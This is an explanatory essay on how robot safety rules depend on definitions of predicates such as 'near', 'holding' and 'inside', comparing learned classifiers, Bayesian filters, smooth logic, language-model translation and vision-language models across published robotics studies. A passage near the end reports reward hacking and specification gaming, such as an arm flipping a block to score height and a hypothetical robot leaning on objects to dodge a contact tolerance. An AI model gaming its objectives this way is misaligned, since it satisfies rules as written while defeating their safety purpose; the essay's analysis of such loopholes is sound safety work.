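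They recorded 120 runs of a robot arm inserting pegs and plugs into holes, across eight tasks, and labelled the stage of the task by hand. For predicates about motion and force, they fitted a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to features they had chosen, such as the size of the force. If force is the only feature, the model is still a threshold on force, but the labelled examples set the threshold. For predicates about images, they adapted an existing image-recognition network using 47,752 camera frames.

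The classifiers were 95 per cent accurate overall. The one for "dropping" was 99 per cent accurate but detected only 58 per cent of actual drops. Drops are rare, so a classifier can miss many of them and still have high accuracy.

A Bayesian filter then combines the scores over time. It keeps a probability for every possible state of the task, called its belief, and updates it at each reading:

> new belief in s ∝ (likelihood of the scores in s) × (sum over earlier states of: chance of moving to s × old belief)

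Suppose a robot is carrying a jar and the filter gives a 1 per cent probability that the robot has lost it. The chance of losing it between readings is also 1 per cent. If each new score is five times more likely when the robot has lost the jar than when it hasn't, the probability of loss rises to 9 per cent after one reading, 36 per cent after two and 74 per cent after three. If the first score were instead 100 times more likely, the probability would rise to 67 per cent after that one reading. A debounce would wait the same number of frames in both cases.

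The filter also learns each classifier's typical errors. If a classifier usually outputs about 0.4 when its predicate is true, then 0.4 can be evidence for "true", even though it is below 0.5.

With the filter, the predicate classifiers identified the stage of the task correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a classifier trained to name the stage directly. On tasks left out of training, the figures were 80 and 38 per cent, which strongly supports learning small, reusable predicates. Migimatsu and colleagues also used the estimates to control the robot on the three most error-prone tasks. The robot succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts, and their method was the only learned one to beat the hand-tuned thresholds on all three tasks.

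The weak point for safety is the probability of moving between states, which Migimatsu and colleagues estimate by counting transitions in their recordings. If the probability of losing the jar were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the filter started with an equally small probability that the jar was gone, it would take four readings suggesting a loss, instead of three, to raise that probability above 50 per cent. If the recordings contained no drops, an uncorrected count would give a probability of zero, and the filter would never report the jar as gone, whatever the evidence.

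A monitor for Rule B can raise an alarm at a probability below 50 per cent, though. An engineer who considers a missed drop much worse than a false alarm can set the limit at 5 per cent, which the first suspicious reading would already exceed. As with any threshold chosen by weighing the harm of different errors, this works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

### Policies that forecast their own predicates

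A newer approach trains the robot's controller and its predicates together. PACTS, which Quartey and colleagues introduced in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), generates a short sequence of movements along with a score for each predicate at each future step. A predicate counts as true when its score is above 0.5. The training labels come from formulas in a simulator or from people who mark a few frames of a recording. In the second case, software carries each label forward to the next marked frame.

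In one demonstration, a simulated robot opened a door and began to line up a block on the other side. The researchers then closed the door. The predicted predicates changed, the planner detected that its plan no longer applied, and the robot reopened the door before finishing the job.

Quartey reports that PACTS predicted predicates with an F1 score of 0.99 in the best configuration on this kind of task, compared with 0.95 for a separate predictor. On two more realistic kitchen tasks, PACTS beat the separate predictor in only two of four configurations.

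These scores are useful for planning but risky as the input to a safety monitor. The model scores the next step before the robot moves, so the score is a forecast. If a jar slips during that step, the score can still indicate that the robot is holding it, and only the next forecast, based on a new image, can correct this. The same network also produces the movements, so one misread image can make both the movements and the forecast wrong. Quartey warns that a score between 0 and 1 is not automatically a calibrated probability, so lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.01 wouldn't necessarily limit the risk to 1 per cent.

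### Fitting a threshold by gradient descent

Engineers can also keep the geometric formula and let software learn its numbers. Gradient descent does this by moving each number in small steps in the direction that reduces some measure of error. Finding that direction requires information about how the error responds to a slight change in the number, and standard geometry software, which works through a series of yes-or-no branches, doesn't provide it.

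In Differentiable SpaTiaL, Luo and colleagues rebuild the SpaTiaL predicates from smooth operations. They replace the maximum of N values with

> smooth max = τ × log( e^(x₁/τ) + … + e^(x_N/τ) )

and define the smooth minimum as the negative of the smooth maximum of the negated values. The number τ sets the amount of smoothing. The smooth maximum is never below the true one and at most τ log N above it, while the smooth minimum is never above the true one and at most τ log N below it.

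The robot whose gaps to a person were 0.90, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.80 metres had a robustness of 0.12 metres under Rule A. With τ at 0.1, the smooth minimum is about 0.57 metres and the robustness falls to 0.07. With τ at 0.01, the default value Luo and colleagues use, the difference from the exact result is negligible. A larger τ makes the result less exact but lets more of the readings influence each step.

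For "always", the error is on the safe side because the smooth minimum understates the margin. "Eventually" takes a maximum, so smoothing it the same way overstates the margin. With τ at 0.01 metres and 100 readings, the overstatement can reach 4.6 cm. If a jar falls short of "inside" by 4 cm at every reading, the smooth version of "eventually inside" is slightly positive, although the jar was never in the bin.

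Luo and colleagues prove that their smooth versions of directional predicates, such as "left of", never overstate the true robustness. Their versions of "close to", "far from" and "inside" can overstate it by a small amount δ, because they nest several smooth operations or measure from sampled points on an object's edge. An engineer should subtract δ from the computed robustness before relying on it.

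Software learned the relations from 30 human demonstrations in which a robot arm moved an object past three boxes. For each box and each phase of the movement, it listed candidate relations, discarded any that a demonstration violated, and kept the two with the most room to spare. It then gave each relation the largest margin that all 30 demonstrations satisfied. Because each margin can be set separately, it equals the relation's smallest robustness in any demonstration, and finding it doesn't require gradient descent. Gradients become more useful when one number affects several predicates.

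The demonstrators therefore supplied the numbers, but the learned formulas would make poor safety rules. Eleven of the 12 use "eventually", which requires a condition to hold only at some point during the phase. For example, one requires the arm to be above a box at some point, and an arm could satisfy that and still hit the box a second later. None of the 12 contains a learned distance for "close to".

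### Language models that write the rule

Few people want to write temporal logic by hand, so several systems use a language model to translate ordinary sentences into it. *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to produce a tree with temporal operators on the branches and spatial predicates at the leaves. Fixed code then checks the tree and turns it into a formula, so the brackets and operators are always in the right places.

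The tree helps most with complicated instructions. An 8-billion-parameter model translated 98 per cent of the simplest test set correctly with or without the tree. On the most deeply nested set, it got 49 per cent right without the tree and 70 per cent with it. The code that checks the tree won't catch the other 30 per cent, because those rules are wrong but syntactically valid.

The leaves in the example output contain a predicate and two objects, such as Above(red block, blue block), but no distance. In the training data, software sampled any tolerances from ranges the researchers had set. If someone asks for the knife to be kept away from people, the language model can choose the right predicate while the distance comes from a setting elsewhere.

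*NL2SpaTiaL* illustrates "close to" with the distance between two objects' centres, whereas *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, from the same research group, uses the distance between their surfaces. Even a perfect translation of "keep the mug close to the laptop" would therefore mean different things in the two systems.

Quartey describes LIMP, a system for mobile robots that also has a language model write the formula. LIMP has eight spatial comparators for distinguishing between objects, as in "the cabinet next to the stove". A point represents each object, and "next to" is true when the two objects' points are closer than a threshold that the researchers fixed for all experiments. For navigation, the robot is "near" an object when it is within a set radius of that object's point. An engineer can set that radius for every object at once, or the language model can infer it from the instruction.

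A model that infers the radius could give a forklift more room than a chair, which a single fixed radius can't do. But the person giving the instruction may never find out what radius the model chose. Before the robot moves, LIMP shows the user its interpretation in English, with lines such as "I should be near the [green_plush_toy]". The user can correct the object or the order of the steps, but LIMP doesn't show the distance.

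LIMP's planning algorithm also uses the same radius for places the robot must reach and places it must avoid. Under an instruction such as "go to the table but never go near the child", raising the radius from 1 metre to 2 keeps the robot farther from the child, but it also counts the robot as having reached the table when it is still 2 metres away. The planner needs separate radii for reaching and avoiding, just as a safety margin requires two versions of "near".

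### Choosing a predicate from what the camera shows

A wet-floor sign is a small obstacle that marks a larger danger. A robot that only avoids collisions will drive neatly round the sign and across the wet floor. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, address this with CORE, which asks a vision-language model what the scene requires. The model replies with safe and unsafe regions, each made from an object and one of four operators:

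| Operator | Region it marks in the image |
|---|---|
| ON | The pixels of a surface, such as the floor |
| NEAR | The pixels of an object, such as a desk |
| AROUND | The object's pixels, expanded with a 50-pixel filter |
| BETWEEN | The objects and the area between them, such as a row of cones |

Other software finds the objects in the image, removes the unsafe regions from the safe ones, and uses a depth camera to project the result onto a floor map. A controller then changes the robot's commands only as much as needed to keep the robot in the safe area.

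CORE kept the robot safe in 28 of 30 simulated trials in which the robot's normal controller steered it toward danger. A version that had to choose its rules before seeing the scene kept it safe in 5, and plain obstacle avoidance in none. In 30 trials on a real four-legged robot, half dangerous and half harmless, CORE succeeded in 26. These results are good evidence that a model can select useful rules for a place nobody described to it in advance.

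The operators' names are less reliable. NEAR has the same implementation as ON, so NEAR(desk) covers only the desk, and a robot 30 cm away is outside it. Rule A written with NEAR would forbid little more than contact. The model has to use AROUND to get a buffer, and its width is fixed in pixels.

A 50-pixel filter adds about 25 pixels on each side if software applies it once. Using the focal lengths that Ravichandran and colleagues give for their cameras, this corresponds to the following widths at the object's distance:

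| Distance from camera | Sideways buffer, simulated robot | Sideways buffer, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 27 cm | 14 cm |
| 5 m | 45 cm | 23 cm |
| 7 m | 64 cm | 32 cm |

The buffer around the same person is therefore wider when they are farther away, and about half as wide for the real robot as for the simulated one. The buffer can extend much farther across the floor in front of an object. In the simulated robot's image, if the camera is level and half a metre above the ground, the 25 pixels below an object 5 metres away cover about 2 metres of floor. Pixels beside a person's head may show a wall several metres behind the person, and the software would mark the danger on the wall.

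CORE is also too slow to evaluate "near" for a knife. The vision-language model takes about 4.4 seconds to respond. In that time, the fast robot and a person walking towards it could close a gap of 11 metres. To avoid blocked views, Ravichandran and colleagues discard measurements within 3 metres of the robot, so a person who steps up to the blade from the side might never appear on the map. They designed CORE for a mobile robot moving through a building, where these limits matter less. They guarantee that at least 90 per cent of journeys stay in the safe region if the estimated detection rates hold, which also suits that job better than carrying a knife.

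### How well do vision-language models judge predicates?

A simpler idea is to show a vision-language model an image and ask whether a predicate is true. *ViPlan* (2025) tests this, and in its household scenes even the best models were right less than 90 per cent of the time on "next to", "open" and "reachable". They did better on "holding" and "inside", which the paper describes as better defined.

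A test like this needs an answer key, and for "next to" the key depends on someone's definition. A low score could mean that the model misread the image or that it used a different cutoff for "next to". A different cutoff may be harmless in a description, but it is an error when a rule sets the threshold at 1.05 metres.

*SkillWrapper* (2025) used a vision-language model to label predicates for two real robots. The model's labels were correct 98.5 per cent of the time for a two-armed Kuka robot but only 86.7 per cent for a Franka arm. On the Franka, mistakes about "holding" and "gripper empty" caused every planning failure. The state of the Franka scene consisted of 11 predicates with their objects filled in, so if errors were independent, the model would get all 11 right in only about one image in five. The true share of fully correct images is probably higher, because the model tended to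 get "holding" and "gripper empty" wrong together.

The two results for "holding" support different conclusions, which suggests that the scene and the camera angle matter a great deal. Newer models probably do better than those in either test, but some of the difficulty lies in the images, and a better vision model can't recover a difference that an image doesn't show. In the peg-insertion experiments, the wrist camera's view was almost identical whether a plug was resting on the surface or had dropped slightly into its hole, but the velocity readings clearly differed.

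### Judgement or measurement?

The case for learned boundaries is that words such as "near" and "holding" don't correspond to fixed numbers or short formulas. A classifier can combine force, motion and images, and can improve as people label more examples. The insertion experiments support this, since the trained predicates controlled the robot better than thresholds experts tuned by hand.

Defenders of explicit geometry can reply that a safety rule must do more than match ordinary speech. Anyone can check a threshold such as "gap at most 1.05 metres" against the robot's stopping distance and add 10 cm for measurement error. A classifier's score is not a distance, so lowering its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the classifier more cautious but doesn't show how many centimetres of error it now tolerates.

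A formula also gives the same answer every time. When Quartey tested LIMP, the language model's output could vary even on its most predictable setting, so Quartey generated each translation three times and used the most common one. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in a kitchen the same sentence could produce a different rule the next day.

Whether a learned boundary is better than a geometric one depends on the predicate. "Near" in Rule A depends on distance, and physics largely determines the threshold, so a learned boundary adds little. Simple geometric tests for "holding" fail in so many ordinary cases that a trained classifier is worth having, at least as a check on the geometric test.

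A hybrid uses the model to recognise the situation and a formula to measure it. CORE has this structure, although its pixel buffer is a weak formula. For Rule A, a vision-language model could identify what the robot is holding and who is in the room, and software could look up the threshold and compare it with the surface gap. For the fast robot, the threshold would be 1.05 metres for an adult and 1.61 metres for a child, who might run.

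The engineer can also restrict what the model may change. If it can only raise the threshold above 1.05 metres, mistaking an adult for a child wastes some time, but a child mistaken for an adult keeps the 1.05-metre threshold, which is too short if the child is running. Starting at 1.61 metres and letting the model lower the threshold for adults would protect a running child until the model classifies the person, but one wrong classification would then remove 56 cm of protection. In a home with children, it may be better to keep 1.61 metres for everyone and not use the model for this.

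## What does a safety rule forbid once its predicates are defined?

What a safety rule forbids depends on which scenes make its predicates true. An engineer who redefines "holding" or "near" therefore changes the rule even if its formula stays the same. The new version may allow dangerous scenes, forbid harmless ones, or never apply.

### Rule A under rival definitions

Suppose "near" means at most 0.5 metres away. An engineer could measure from the centre of a 30 cm knife or from its tip, and to the person's torso or to the nearer hand. In every scene in the table, the robot grips the knife firmly. An outstretched hand is 60 cm in front of the torso.

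| Scene | Centre to torso | Tip to torso | Centre to hand | Tip to hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tip is 10 cm from an outstretched hand | 0.85 m, allowed | 0.70 m, allowed | 0.25 m, forbidden | 0.10 m, forbidden |
| The tip is 40 cm from the stomach of someone with both hands behind their head | 0.55 m, allowed | 0.40 m, forbidden | 0.9 m, allowed | 0.8 m, allowed |
| The robot offers the knife handle first, with the handle 25 cm from an outstretched hand | 1.00 m, allowed | 1.15 m, allowed | 0.40 m, forbidden | 0.55 m, allowed |

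Rule A allows all three scenes when distance is measured from centre to torso, including the one with a blade 10 cm from someone's fingers. None of the four versions forbids all three scenes, but the rule would if it used the surface gap between the knife and the whole body, which is 10, 40 and 25 cm in the three scenes.

It is debatable whether the rule should forbid the third scene, because careful people pass a knife by offering the handle. Measuring from the knife's tip to the person's hand allows the offer but still forbids the handover, since the tip is only 30 cm from the hand when the person takes the handle.

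The next table varies the definition of "holding" instead. The first version requires two fingers to touch the knife. The second requires that contact to last five frames, or a quarter of a second. The third requires two fingers to touch the knife and the knife to move with the hand. In each scene the knife is near someone, or comes near them, by every measure.

| What happens to the knife | Two fingers touch it | Contact for five frames | Touching and moving with the hand |
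|---|---|---|---|
| The robot carries it in a firm grip | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| The robot grips it for four frames, then lets go | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| It pivots quickly between the fingers | forbidden | forbidden | allowed while it turns |
| One fingertip pushes it across a table | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| It lies on a tray that the robot carries | allowed | allowed | allowed |
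| The robot throws it from 2 metres away | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The robot holds it still and a person walks up | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The third version stops applying while the knife spins in the grip, when the robot has least control over it, even though this version sounds the most careful. The second version can forbid some throws by accident, because its label stays true for up to 0.25 seconds after the fingers open. A knife thrown at 3 metres per second travels 75 cm in that time, so if the robot throws it from 1 metre away, it comes within 0.5 metres of the person while the software still counts it as held.

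No version covers the push or the tray, because all three require two-finger contact with the knife itself. Broader predicates such as "carrying" and "moving" would cover both. A throw needs another rule, because the robot can't control the knife once it's in the air. "Never let go of a knife unless something supports it" would work. It would also prevent a robot from satisfying Rule A by dropping the knife as soon as someone approaches.

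In the last scene, the robot breaks Rule A without moving. ManiGuard's exemption for violations that occur before the arm has touched anything wouldn't help, because the robot is already holding the knife. A fairer rule would state what the robot has to do next, as Huang and colleagues do for doors and drawers. If a door hits an obstacle while the robot is moving it, the robot must start to retract within five seconds, but it doesn't have to fully open or close the door. For a knife, the rule could require the robot to either stop or begin moving the blade away within a fraction of a second, though an engineer would then have to define "moving away".

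### Rule B and a half-inserted plate

Suppose the robot lets go of the 26 cm plate from the earlier example when 14 cm of it is past the cupboard's doorway. Rule B allows this under the box-centre test but forbids it under SafeManip's strict interior, which starts 3 cm behind the doorway. The two tests disagree when between 13 and 16 cm of the plate is past the doorway.

Those 3 cm can matter if there is food on the plate. If a 500-gram plate carries 300 grams of food centred 8 cm from the plate's middle, on the side facing the room, the combined centre of mass is 3 cm closer to the room than the plate's middle. With 14 cm of the plate inside the cupboard, the centre of mass is 2 cm outside, so the plate tips out when the robot lets go. With 16 cm inside, the centre of mass is right at the cupboard's edge.

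Huang and colleagues' own version of Rule B seems to have a bigger problem. Their published template uses strong until, but the rule that runs uses weak until. It starts when the object enters the strict interior, and it forbids the robot from letting go until the object is inside that same interior. The object is already inside at that point, so the rule is satisfied immediately, because an until is satisfied as soon as its second condition is true.

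If the software works as documented, no robot can violate this rule. If the robot lets go with 14 cm of the plate inside, the rule hasn't started. At just over 16 cm, the rule starts and is satisfied in the same frame. The code may separate the two labels in a way the description leaves out. If it doesn't, the engineer could start the rule when any part of the object crosses the doorway.

### A grasp rule that failed in both directions

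Huang and colleagues give a detailed account of another rule that went wrong. It began as "once grasped, keep the grasp stable until release":

> always (grasped → (stable grasp until released))

The arrow means "implies". This template uses strong until, so the release has to happen. If a recording ends while the robot is still holding a cup, the monitor reports a violation, even if the robot has held it perfectly steadily.

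The template also produces the opposite error. If a cup slips out of a closing gripper and lands on something, the software can classify the landing as a release and count the rule as satisfied. Contact readings can also drop out for a single frame, which can look like a release while the cup is still in the gripper.

Two rules replaced it:

> always (grasped → (in sync weak-until not raw grasp))
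>
> always (dropped → (released or (not left gripper until grasped)))

The first rule requires the object to move with the hand for as long as the robot holds it. The rule uses the "weak until" operator, so a recording can end mid-hold without violating the rule. The requirement ends when the raw label turns false, and that label is not debounced.

The second rule applies whenever a grasp ends and requires evidence that the release was intentional. The part in the inner brackets allows a brief loss of contact if the object stays within the gripper's box until the grasp resumes.

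| What happens | Template | Replacement rules |
|---|---|---|
| The recording ends while the robot holds a cup steadily | violated | satisfied |
| A cup slips out of a closing gripper and falls 50 cm | can be satisfied | violated |
| A cup slips out of a closing gripper and falls 15 cm | can be satisfied | probably satisfied |

The last row shows that the repair is incomplete. Like the jar that slipped into the bin, a cup that falls less than about 20 cm lands before the software registers the end of the grasp, so the accident probably counts as a release. A separate rule requires the cup to settle within five seconds, so the monitor can still detect a cup that rolls away. A cup that lands upright and stays there passes all three rules, which may be fine for a plastic cup, but a wine glass could crack.

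Splitting the template also lets the monitor count unsteady grasps and uncontrolled drops separately, so an engineer can see which one a robot is prone to.

### A hard blow can pass

SafeManip's contact rule forbids the robot, or anything it is holding, from touching objects that have no part in the task. The software reports a violation only when the contact has lasted more than 20 frames, just over a second, and it has no threshold for force.

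An arm that swings into a wine glass and knocks it to the floor may touch it for only one or two frames, which the contact rule allows. The rules about dropping don't apply, because the robot never grasped the glass. But a forearm resting gently against a cupboard for 1.05 seconds breaks the contact rule. The rule exempts contact with the object that the robot is supposed to move, however hard the impact.

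The tolerance has a large effect on the results. When Huang and colleagues doubled it to 40 frames, agreement fell to 75 per cent. A longer tolerance can only remove violations, so about 25 of the 81 confirmed violations disappeared. The software doesn't measure force, so nobody can say how many violations would appear if force counted.

### Rules that never apply

A rule of the form "if P, then Q" counts as satisfied if P never happens, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Rule A has this form: "if the robot is holding the knife, the knife is not near a person". If a finger-width check misses a knife gripped by its blade, "holding" is never true, and the robot satisfies Rule A wherever it takes the knife.

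Six of SafeManip's 20 rules never apply in LIBERO, a collection of mostly tabletop tasks. For example, a rule about touching clean things after raw food can't apply in scenes with no raw food. A rule that never applies can't be violated, but Huang and colleagues call such results "vacuous satisfactions, not passes". To avoid giving robots credit for them, they divide each rule's violations by the number of times it was triggered.

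This correction is sensible, but clumsiness can distort it. On tasks of similar complexity, failed runs trigger fewer different rules than successful ones but trigger them more often in total, because the robot keeps retrying, regrasping and bumping into things. Suppose one robot needs ten grasps to move a cup and drops it once on every run. Another needs one grasp and drops the cup on one run in ten. Both average one drop per ten grasps, even though the first drops the cup every time it is used. Huang and colleagues also ranked the policies by the share of runs with a violation and got the same order, so the distortion didn't affect the overall ranking here.

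### Rules that contradict each other

Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot adds a handover rule, "do not let go of the knife until it is near the person". If "near" means within 0.5 metres in both this rule and Rule A, the new rule requires the robot to hold the knife until "near" becomes true, and Rule A forbids the robot from holding it from that step on. The robot can deliver the knife without breaking either rule only by letting go in that step, half a metre from the person.

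Safety margins remove even this option. If measurements can be wrong by 0.1 metres, Rule A needs a threshold of 0.6 metres and the handover rule needs 0.4. Between those distances, the handover rule requires the robot to keep holding the knife, which Rule A forbids. The robot can still satisfy both rules by never bringing the knife within 0.6 metres of anyone. A monitor would then report no violations, even though the person would never get the knife.

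Different definitions can resolve the conflict. Rule A could require the knife's tip to stay more than 20 cm from the person, while the handover rule could require the end of the handle to be within 5 cm of their hand. When the robot offers a 30 cm knife with the handle toward the person, the tip can be 35 cm from their hand, which satisfies both rules.

Rules A and B can also conflict. If the robot is carrying a knife to a drawer and someone walks up, Rule A forbids holding the knife and Rule B forbids letting go of it. The engineer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

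### Why optimised robots end up at the boundary

A true-or-false rule doesn't rank the actions it allows, so a planner that also minimises time or distance will go right up to the rule's limit. Suppose the direct route to the sink would take the knife within 0.3 metres of a seated person. The shortest route that Rule A allows bends just enough to touch the 0.5 metre line, where the slightest error would break the rule. Likewise, a robot minimising time under Rule B will let go of the plate as soon as "inside" becomes true.

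There is reason to be cautious about thresholds tested only on human demonstrations, because the demonstrations probably contain few borderline cases. A robot trained to work quickly could end up near the threshold on every run.

The peg-standing robot of Atasever and colleagues shows the danger, because its loose definition of "upright" let it release the peg too early.

In 2017, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

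Such behaviour is common in machine learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of which satisfied a goal as written but not its purpose.

Researchers have also built loopholes to study them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated walking robot whose sensor malfunctions when the contact force exceeds 400 and the speed exceeds 3.5, both in the simulator's units. The fault adds ten times the contact force to the robot's reward. A standard learning algorithm trained with this bonus scored lower on the intended measure than one trained without it. In another test, with a robot arm, the same algorithm consistently found the loophole once a target happened to fall inside the region that triggered it.

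The slack a threshold leaves can be useful, though. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flying robot learns to hook an object while software penalises abrupt changes in its commands. Without a threshold, the robot's commands changed very little, and it learned the task only with a very light penalty. With a threshold, it succeeded even when the penalty was 100 times heavier. Moderate changes to the penalty made little difference to how smoothly it moved, which suggests the threshold mattered more.

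Huang et al. and Peng et al. both suggest using their monitors to train robots. If an engineer trained a robot this way using only SafeManip's contact rule, the robot could learn to lean on a forbidden object for 20 frames, lift off for one and lean on it again. It would be in contact 95 per cent of the time without violating the rule.

### How far do violation rates depend on definitions?

Peng and colleagues tested three learned policies on their ManiGuard benchmark before training them on its tasks. The monitor counted 78 to 83 per cent of the runs as safe, but the policies completed at most 1.8 per cent of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of the safe runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. Across all runs in which the arm did touch one, the policies broke a rule 30 to 54 per cent of the time.

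To separate safety from inaction, Peng and colleagues split the violation rate into two factors:

> violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate in those runs

Training the policy π0 on safe demonstrations reduced the violation rate among runs with contact from about 30 to 25 per cent. But the overall violation rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent, because the share of runs with contact rose from 56 to 96 per cent.

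This split also depends on a definition. Any contact between the arm and a relevant object counts as activity, including a knock with the elbow. If the software required a grasp instead, a robot that knocked over a jar without grasping anything would count as inactive.

The benchmark's best-known result is that 6 to 21 per cent of the trained policies' successful runs broke a safety rule. That figure depends heavily on one group of tasks, in which the robot retrieves an object from a crowded table without toppling or dropping anything. These tasks accounted for about 70 to 77 per cent of each policy's successes, and none of those successes counted as unsafe. The table shows the result with and without these tasks, calculated from the published counts for the standard test conditions.

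| Trained policy | Successful runs | Unsafe share | Unsafe share without the crowded-table tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 191 | 6% | 20% (12 of 59) |
| π0 | 192 | 16% | 52% (30 of 58) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 118 | 21% | 76% (25 of 33) |
| SmolVLA | 57 | 21% | 92% (12 of 13) |

The last column is based on few runs, especially for SmolVLA, and the remaining tasks are harder. Still, it suggests that the headline figure reflects the mix of tasks as much as the policies.

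The monitor reported no violations in the simulated crowded-table tasks, which is suspicious because the arm touched a relevant object in about 4,000 runs across all policies and conditions. Any object on the table except a container of liquid counts as upright at a tilt of up to 45 degrees, and no rule forbids shoving it. A robot could push a bowl 20 cm across the table, or tilt it by 40 degrees, and still count as safe. The person who judged the physical runs, however, counted many violations by π0.5 in one crowded-table scene.

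Simulated bowls may also be harder to knock over than real ones, so the definitions may not be the only cause. Peng and colleagues could check this without running the robots again, because their verdicts depend only on the recorded motion. They could rescore the runs with a limit of 15 degrees, then add a rule against shoving. If the count were still zero, the simulator's physics would be the more likely explanation.

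### How to expose the effect of a definition

Rescoring works best on borderline recordings, such as ones where the robot let go of a plate with 10 to 20 cm of it inside, or carried a knife past someone at 0.4 to 0.6 metres. An engineer can apply two definitions to each recording and watch those where the verdicts differ. The viewer that Huang and colleagues built for their audit would suit this because it plays the original video beside a reconstruction from the recorded data. The reviewer should judge the scene before seeing the monitor's answer.

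Replaying old recordings can't show how a robot would exploit a new definition, because a robot that planned around that definition would have moved differently.

Software can also search for scenes that nobody has recorded. For two definitions p₁ and p₂ of the same predicate, it looks for a physical state x where

> p₁(x) is true and p₂(x) is false, or the reverse

In *Counterexample-Guided Repair for Symbolic-Geometric Action Abstractions*, Thomason and Kress-Gazit (2021) use this idea to correct a robot's description of its own actions. After each correction, their software searches for states where the old and new definitions disagree, tries the action in those states and checks which definition predicted the result.

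In one simulated experiment, the gripper had to be within 10 cm of an object to pick it up, but the software started with an estimate of 50 cm. The estimate moved towards 10 cm during each trial, which ended after the software had made five wrong predictions.

A second experiment shows why a person should check the result. The robot also had to align its gripper with the object to within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Some trials produced nearly the right rule. Others produced rules that fitted the observations just as well but made no sense, including one that let the robot pick up objects from 4.1 metres away. Thomason and Kress-Gazit suggest showing a person the candidate rules that fit equally well.

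For Rule A, the engineer can't find the right answer by trying the action on someone, but the search is still useful. If the software compared "centre to hand" with "tip to hand", it could find that they disagree when the robot offers a knife handle first. The engineer could then ask the people who will live with the robot whether to allow that action.

These people could also see the truth set. For "near", software could shade everything within 0.5 metres of a person on a camera image, so that a mistake such as measuring only from the torso would be obvious when the person reached out an arm. "Holding" depends on too many quantities to draw, but a few pictures from either side of the boundary would help. For "inside", one picture may be enough. They would look at a plate sticking nearly 10 cm out of the cupboard and say whether the robot may let go.
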